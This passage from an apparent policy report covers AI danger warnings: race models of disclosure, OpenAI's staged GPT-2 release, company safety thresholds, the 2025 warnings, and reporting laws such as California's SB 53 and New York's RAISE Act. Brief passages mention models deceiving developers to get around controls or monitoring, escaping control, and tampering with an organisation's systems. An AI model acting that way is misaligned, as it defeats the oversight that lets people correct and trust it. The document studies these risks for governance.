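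exp(*m k*₁) / [exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)].

A state that leads by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20. The 2013 model is the case where *m* is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. With *µ* = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the threshold was *m* = 6. Below that, even a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting back on safety, since luck may decide the race anyway. With private information, a weak state that suspects it is behind may still take risks in the hope of winning, whereas it might give up if it could see how far behind it was. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of a related race, also found that a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

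The examples Emery-Xu and colleagues give come mostly from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated what a close rival could do, and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The missile case also differs from the model, because Khrushchev's boast was false and states in the model learn the truth.

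Decisiveness is hard to measure in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. AI companies that build successive versions of similar models may therefore be in the range where public information does harm. But they also compete repeatedly, so a company that falls behind with one model can recover with the next.

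### Applying the race models to a danger warning

Some of the assumptions fit AI companies well. A company can save time by testing less, it would usually rather win than see a competitor win, and a test result that shows danger can reveal how advanced its models are. If a warning shows a competitor that it is only a little behind, the competitor may well cut its own testing short.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each side then took fewer precautions, because they did less to prevent a disaster. This version fits AI better than the original, since an unreleased model can do harm whether or not its developer is ahead.

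When information is public in these models, every competitor learns every other competitor's exact capability. A warning doesn't fit this assumption because it describes only one company's model, in one domain, in words the company chose. Competitors can compare the warning with their own results and estimate the gap, while the company that issued it learns nothing about them. Neither race model covers this one-sided case, and Emery-Xu and colleagues left voluntary disclosure to future research.

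Capability is also fixed in the race models, so learning about a rival does not make anyone more capable. In practice, a warning may show competitors what to try, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, so the models understate the harm disclosure can do.

These models also leave out the main benefit of a warning, which is the extra time it gives defenders. They include no mail-server maintainers who could repair their software after a warning, and no government that could make every team slow down. The chance of disaster depends only on the competitors' precautions. So the models can show how a warning might make a race more dangerous, but not whether the extra time would be worth that danger.

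### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in a similar style for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

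OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data, and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code to generate text with it.

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

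At this point, there was little evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI had published scores on standard language tests and impressive, hand-picked samples of the model's writing. It had not published any measurement of how often the text fooled readers or how useful it would be to a propagandist. Studies of both questions came later, while the full model was still private.

### Nine months of staged release

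In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of the model over time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It also gave selected researchers private access to the larger versions.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released | What OpenAI provided with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The technical paper and code for generating text |
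| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help researchers learn to detect it |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model and a tool for detecting its text |

OpenAI's earliest posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.

OpenAI did not tie these releases to a fixed test result. In May, it weighed how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others would build something similar, and whether there were signs of misuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it believed many others could already train a model that good. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said it might reconsider because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter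 version. It did not say how serious the findings or misuse would have to be.

Four universities and research institutes studied GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin investigated whether the model's text could still be detected after somebody retrained it on a particular subject. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

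Cornell also compared the model's sizes. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI gave the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason for releasing the full model. One of the clearest benefits of releasing in stages was that OpenAI could estimate how much additional harm the next release might do.

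The Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so.

OpenAI's detection tool caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 online posts came from GPT-2, a tool that caught 95% of those but also flagged 5% of the human posts would be right about 95 posts and wrong about 495. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

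OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not found them doing it, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Only the smaller versions had been public until then, so the finding is consistent both with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous and with the delay having prevented harm.

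### The charge that the warning was publicity

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results without the model. François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, called the announcement an irresponsible publicity stunt that spread fear. Others found it ironic that an organisation named OpenAI was becoming less open.

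The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity rested partly on how it had treated the press. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had received early access to the large model under an embargo, while no researchers that he knew of had. A post on Zeus News cited a *Guardian* headline about bracing for "the robot apocalypse" and a *Wired* headline that called the model too dangerous to make public. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a theory that OpenAI had withheld the model to attract such stories and make its safety work look more valuable.

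OpenAI gave journalists early access to GPT-2, which shows that it wanted attention but doesn't show why. Anyone who wants to warn the public also needs press coverage, and OpenAI had said that people would need to become more sceptical of text they read online. Gardner's stronger complaint was that reporters could try the model before independent experts could test OpenAI's claims about it. OpenAI partly corrected this in May, three months after the headlines, by sharing the larger versions with researchers. Critics made the same charge in 2026 when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

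Another objection was that withholding the model would achieve little because others would soon copy it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had made an open-source version. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text generated by similar models.

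Some critics thought that openness was the best protection. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which is less useful for deception now that people know photographs can be faked. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Photoshop comparison is a good argument for telling the public what a model can do, but a weaker one for releasing it, since people can learn from samples and a small version that convincing fake text exists.

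OpenAI replied that it was practising for more dangerous systems. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some because none existed. In November, OpenAI said that other groups had released larger models since August, but that it had kept to its plan to give developers a complete test case to learn from. By then, the delay offered very little protection and was useful mainly as practice.

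Some outsiders accepted this reasoning. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release did little in this case because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Which predictions came true

OpenAI and its critics had both predicted that others would soon copy GPT-2, and several groups did so within about six months. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. For GPT-2 the answer was fairly clearly yes, so OpenAI could claim at most to have delayed them briefly.

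OpenAI was right that other developers would try staged release. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington did so with Grover, a model that generated news articles, and the AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model. But staging works only while the developer controls the model. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to release the weights afterward. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

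*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) offered a way to address Gardner's complaint about who got early access. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose which outsiders could study a model before its full release. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access.

According to Wasil and colleagues, the 2020 release of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, probably helped similar models spread faster by creating publicity, revealing technical insights and encouraging open-source tools. The effect of the publicity is hard to separate from that of the technical information, so GPT-3's release is weaker evidence about the effects of a warning that reveals no methods.

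OpenAI had also predicted in 2018 that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and in the GPT-2 announcement it said those concerns might grow. By 2023, other developers had moved in the same direction. Anthropic, by then run by Dario Amodei, who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, said it rarely published research on improving AI capabilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

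## 2023–2025: Company danger thresholds and the first advance warnings

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it never specified what finding would make it stop. Safety frameworks let companies state such conditions in advance. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's framework in May 2024.

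Google DeepMind (2024) described the dangers as "beyond the reach of present-day models". Just over a year later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each announced that a model was near a danger threshold or might have crossed one.

### What a threshold adds to a warning

A threshold lets a company say which danger a model may pose, how serious that danger is and what the company has promised to do about it, instead of only that it is worried about the model.

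In its policy of May 2025, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use them. It compared what attackers could do with the model to what they could have done with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but no expertise. A model that crossed the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were meant to stop most thieves from copying the weights and to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. If Anthropic announced that a model needed ASL-3, readers of the policy could therefore infer a good deal about the model's possible danger and the safeguards it required.

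That works only while the definition stays the same. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it has redefined it repeatedly. In May 2025, the test was whether "effective compute" would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic estimated that it had grown 35-fold in an average year, so two years' growth in one meant an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

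Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead applies the threshold when capabilities are improving, or will improve, at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. If the normal rate were ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 81-fold. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of an acceleration that feeds on itself, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may be improvements, but readers told that a company has met a threshold now need to know which version it used.

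### Whom the companies promise to tell

Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic safeguards, but set no deadline. It would publish summaries of the test results and safeguards when it deployed the model. If it kept the model private, it expected to share the details with the government instead.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, in effect since 8 July, no longer contains the promise to notify the US government, although Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents. The main new promise is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic launches a model. Each report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models, describes the safeguards and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

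A Risk Report covers every public model and some internal ones. Anthropic must include an internal model if it could pose much greater risks than earlier models in automated research or misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that the model poses those risks.

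OpenAI and Google have made no comparable promise to tell the public about an unreleased model by a set date. But Anthropic's 30 days begin only when it concludes that the risks are much greater. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 20 April, it can publish on 20 May, 80 days after internal use began, and still keep its promise. The 30-day rule also doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic must analyse only when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

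Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it must acknowledge each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic must commission a complete outside review when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on changes to the policy, can also require a review, though that review may be private or cover only part of the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

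After the change, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August disclosed two unreleased models that the company could have kept from the public until launch under the 2025 policy. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the models, called Model 1 and Model 2, are successors to Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using Model 2, the more capable of the two, heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

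OpenAI's framework, last rewritten in April 2025, lets the company decide whether to announce a danger before a major deployment, as it did with Astra. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The 2025 rewrite also changed what OpenAI might have to disclose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced the framework's scale to two levels, High and Critical, and removed the risk of AI-driven persuasion from it. OpenAI still works on that risk through other policies, but it has no persuasion threshold that it could report a model had crossed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the new framework did not yet specify the safeguards for a Critical model. The public would have learned from a Critical rating how dangerous OpenAI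 thought a model was, but little about how the company would respond.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities only if a model reaches a "critical capability level" and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information may include test results and plans for safeguards. Google "may also consider" telling other organisations. The clause does not mention the public and sets no deadline.

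Because of the word "unmitigated", this clause doesn't require Google to tell anyone that the model reached the critical level if Google decides that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. In practice, Google publishes more than the clause requires. For instance, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers Google's assessments of the model for CBRN and cyber risks.

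Version 3.1, dated April 2026, also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. It was still the newest version in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google now has more thresholds to test against, but the disclosure clause applies only to the critical ones.

xAI's August 2025 framework had a different trigger. The company said it would immediately contact law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, including a loss of control over a model. This commitment does not cover a model with worrying test results that nobody is yet about to misuse.

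### The warnings of 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, which it described as a precaution. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold but, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. It activated the safeguards because its own policy required it to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

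One of the tests behind the decision asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had help from Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The difference is large, but a written exercise does not show how many participants could have produced a weapon. Anthropic disclosed the domain, the threshold and the main safeguards, and published test scores in the system card, so parts of the announcement reached level 4. The safeguards included classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous ones, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic had called these safeguards provisional, but in its 2026 policy it promises to "maintain or improve on" them.

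Google's warning, about cyberattacks, appeared in the technical report on Gemini 2.5, which was available by 17 June, when Gemini 2.5 Pro went on general release. The model had passed an "alert threshold", which Google sets slightly below a critical level to show that a model may soon reach it. Google thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below the critical level but that a revised version might reach it in the next few months. Google gave the domain, the threshold and some results, and said it would test more often and work faster on safeguards.

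In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and reported that the model had also passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. This did not disprove the forecast, which was about what was possible. But the rules also let Google respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it decides a model is still far from the critical level. Unless Google explains any such change, outsiders can't tell whether two alerts a few months apart mean the same thing.

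On 18 June, OpenAI warned the public that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. It based the warning on the trend in its models' abilities and did not report that any model had already reached that level. It also outlined the safeguards it was preparing, including training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people used them.

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI released the agent on 17 July. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating it as High as a precaution. The agent's system card described the tests and safeguards. Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and took the same precaution with its reasoning version.

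OpenAI's last warning of the year, on 10 December, was about cybersecurity. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

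All five warnings were public. The lead time in the table runs from the warning to the release of the model it concerned. For forecasts that named no model, it runs to the release of the first model the company treated as having crossed the threshold. Google announced no crossing that year, so its row uses the release of the next major model.

| Date in 2025 | Company and danger | Trigger | Content level | Release | Lead time |
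|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic, CBRN weapons | Tests could not rule out a crossing | 2 to 4 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 0 days |
| By 17 June | Google, cyberattacks | A model passed the alert threshold | 2 and 3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November (still below the critical level) | 154 days |
| 18 June | OpenAI, biology | Trend in abilities | 2, with an outline of safeguards | ChatGPT agent, 17 July | 29 days |
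| 17 July | OpenAI, biology | Precautionary decision about a finished model | 2 to 4 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July | 0 days |
| 10 December | OpenAI, cyberattacks | Rising test scores | 2 and 3 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |

The two notices about a finished model that might have crossed a threshold came out on the day of its release. Customers learned from them which safeguards to expect, and everyone else learned that the company had taken the danger seriously. Only the forecasts gave firms that screen DNA orders time to prepare.

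Counting earlier remarks in system cards would make the lead times longer. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published on 24 February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3. Opus 4 followed 87 days later. On 25 February, in the card for its deep research tool, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, 142 days before it released ChatGPT agent. Specialists who read system cards closely had several months' notice, but a hospital or local health department was unlikely to find a forecast about a future model in the documentation of an existing one.

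The figures also depend on which release counts. The day after its December warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which it did not treat as High in cybersecurity. Anyone who thought the warning referred to the next model had one day's notice of a level of danger that OpenAI did not think the model had reached. The lead times also exclude the period when staff were already using a model, so if the main risk is theft or misuse inside the company, a warning 29 days before release may still come too late.

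### What "we cannot rule it out" means

In a safety framework, a company "can't rule out" that a model has crossed a danger threshold if it hasn't shown that the model is safely below it. The phrase doesn't imply that a crossing is unlikely, as it does in ordinary speech. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to identify the likely ways a model could cause harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that skilled testers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out. If any part of that case failed, Anthropic could not rule out a crossing.

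So the phrase tells readers little about how likely it is that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a company will declare a model above or below the threshold only if it is at least 95% sure. It would then use the same phrase for a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold and one with a 90% chance. A water company or a vaccine maker might respond very differently to those two figures.

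The phrase can also reflect a change in the tests instead of the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for a long period in which models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Something similar happened with one of its automated research thresholds, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like, which the conclusion alone would not have shown.

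Anthropic responded by making disclosure depend less on the verdict. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. This is a better rule for uncertain cases because the company can tell the public what it knows without first settling an argument about a definition.

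### Acting on suspicion and speaking about it

The case for acting before the evidence is complete rests on the difference between two mistakes. If a company adds safeguards that a model didn't need, it spends money and its classifiers refuse some legitimate questions from biologists. If it leaves them out and the model is dangerous, somebody may use it to kill people. With *C* as the cost of the safeguards, *L* as the harm they would prevent if the model had crossed the threshold, and *p* as the probability that it has, the safeguards are worth adding when

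*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the company should add them once the probability of a crossing passes 1%. The true numbers are unknown, but waiting until a crossing is more likely than not would be a serious error as long as the possible harm is far greater than the cost of the safeguards.

Time is another reason for precaution. Anthropic aimed to finish its full tests and its decision within about a month, and safeguards take time to build. Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 and neither the safeguards nor an adequate substitute was ready, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model and, if the security part was missing, delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of equally capable models until that security was in place. Building the safeguards early made these outcomes less likely. A company therefore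 has a commercial reason for precaution as well as a safety one, so a precautionary launch is weak evidence that it accepted a sacrifice.

Whether to announce a suspicion is a separate decision from whether to add safeguards. Unlike a classifier, which can protect people without their knowledge, an announcement helps only if somebody can use it. It also carries risks that safeguards do not, such as directing attackers toward a particular danger. If the suspicion is about biology, the company might tell a government and DNA suppliers what its tests found, and tell the public only the domain, the threshold and that the result is uncertain. There is still a good argument for this short public notice, because it lets users know why the model refuses certain questions and puts the company's view on record before anyone knows how events will turn out.

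The objection is that such notices soon become uninformative if a company issues them for every model. If two of ten models are dangerous and the company warns about all ten, a reader who sees a warning learns nothing about that model, and the chance that it is dangerous is still 20%. If the company warns about four, including both dangerous ones, the chance after a warning is 50%, and better tests would raise it further. The December 2025 notice was close to the first case because OpenAI applied it to "each new model". That made sense for its own engineers, who had to be ready for any of them, but outsiders got only a general forecast and couldn't tell which release should concern them most.

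A standing precaution can also hide how unsure a company is about whether its model crossed the threshold, or remove the need to find out. Once the safeguards are in place, the launch can go ahead either way, and further testing costs money. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it needed more detailed study to settle the question, but it did not set a date for an answer.

This is a reason to make the announcement more precise, but not to delay safeguards, which work whether or not anybody reads it. A company could give a rough probability, say which result raised its concern and what evidence would change its mind, and name a date for its next statement. Readers could then distinguish a weak suspicion from a strong one, and later check how often each proved correct. OpenAI did some of this in its August 2026 notice on Astra, explaining that its concern came from tests over the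 previous few days and that it had reached its conclusion only the night before.

### Forecasts and models that already exist

A company can issue a forecast before it has any test results, and a forecast reveals less than a result would. OpenAI's June 2025 biology notice did not identify a particular set of weights worth stealing or reveal to rivals which method had worked. Governments and suppliers could begin preparing while OpenAI was still building its safeguards.

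But a forecast this vague is hard to act on or check. "Upcoming models" could mean one next month or several over the next two years, and if the next model doesn't reach the threshold, the company can say it meant a later one. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that it would treat a model as High in biology by the end of September. People could have judged that prediction three months later.

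A statement about an existing model can include test scores and describe safeguards, and outside evaluators can test the same model. That makes it more useful than a forecast to defenders who need to know what an attacker could do today. It also reveals more to competitors, and it comes late if the company waits until launch. A company can publish a forecast when the trend becomes clear, then replace it with a statement about a specific model as soon as it has results, without waiting for release.

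The difference is easy to blur. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met its threshold for automated research, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

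Anthropic's definition allows this because it covers a doubling of progress that the company either observes or expects. Acting on an expectation is sensible if safeguards take months to build. But someone who read only the prospectus might think Anthropic already had a model that had doubled the pace of progress, while someone who read only the system card might think no threshold had been met.

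A company may also forecast something that has already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic already had models past an early-warning threshold in July. A company that describes a danger as imminent should therefore say when it last tested for that danger and on which model.

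## 2023–2026: Legal reporting duties and the dispute over what should trigger them

Every warning that companies issued in 2025 was voluntary, and companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Governments began to impose reporting duties in October 2023. Their rules have used four triggers: the computing power used in training, a model's release, a scheduled date, and a serious accident. None of these rules requires a company to report simply because it has found that its model is dangerous.

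### The US order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training used about a fifth of that. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

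The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order listed several dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons and the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

This trigger can come very early, because a company knows how much computing power it plans to use before it has a model. It also leaves little to dispute, because operations can be counted, while a company can argue about whether its model is dangerous. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing power, and a model above the threshold may be harmless.

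In September 2024, Commerce proposed to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to notify the department of any qualifying training they had done in the past quarter or planned for the next six months, then answer its questions about their training, security and test results within 30 days. Neither the notices nor the answers would have been public. Commerce never finalized the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

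### California's SB 53

California then passed its own law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, full text in AGORA, 2025). It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving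 expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The cyberattack clause therefore doesn't cover a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge.

When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the part outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report. The report is due at deployment, so a company can publish it on launch day and give no advance notice.

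SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for evaluating or helping develop the model. On a plain reading, a company that lets a few software firms use its model to search their own products for flaws has deployed it and must publish a report, while use by the company's own staff, even all day, is not deployment.

A separate duty covers internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. SB 53 doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so the company may be able to leave out the model's name and test scores. The company would have a harder time avoiding the duty by making no assessments, because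 its published framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

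- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

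Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A company has no incident to report if it discovers that its model can break into hospital networks, or if someone steals the model's weights but has not yet hurt anybody.

The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, OES will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents that does not name companies. A company may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The rule makes sense for a test method that would help an attacker, but the company first decides what is necessary.

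A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It can still stay silent. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Outsiders have already alleged breaches.

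The state can also learn of a danger from employees. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and from using contracts to prevent such warnings. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the model hasn't been released or used internally, so an employee could lawfully report a dangerous model as soon as the company discovered the danger. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

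### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with a version that copies most of SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk, and the report required at release. The law also has the same rule on redactions, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows.

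New York's rules are mostly stricter than California's. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. Developers send quarterly summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule.

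New York's new office can also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 lets California officials forward incident reports and employees' warnings, but doesn't mention the summaries. If a summary revealed a new threat to water systems, New York could clearly send it to a federal cybersecurity agency, while California's lawyers might first have to establish that the state was allowed to.

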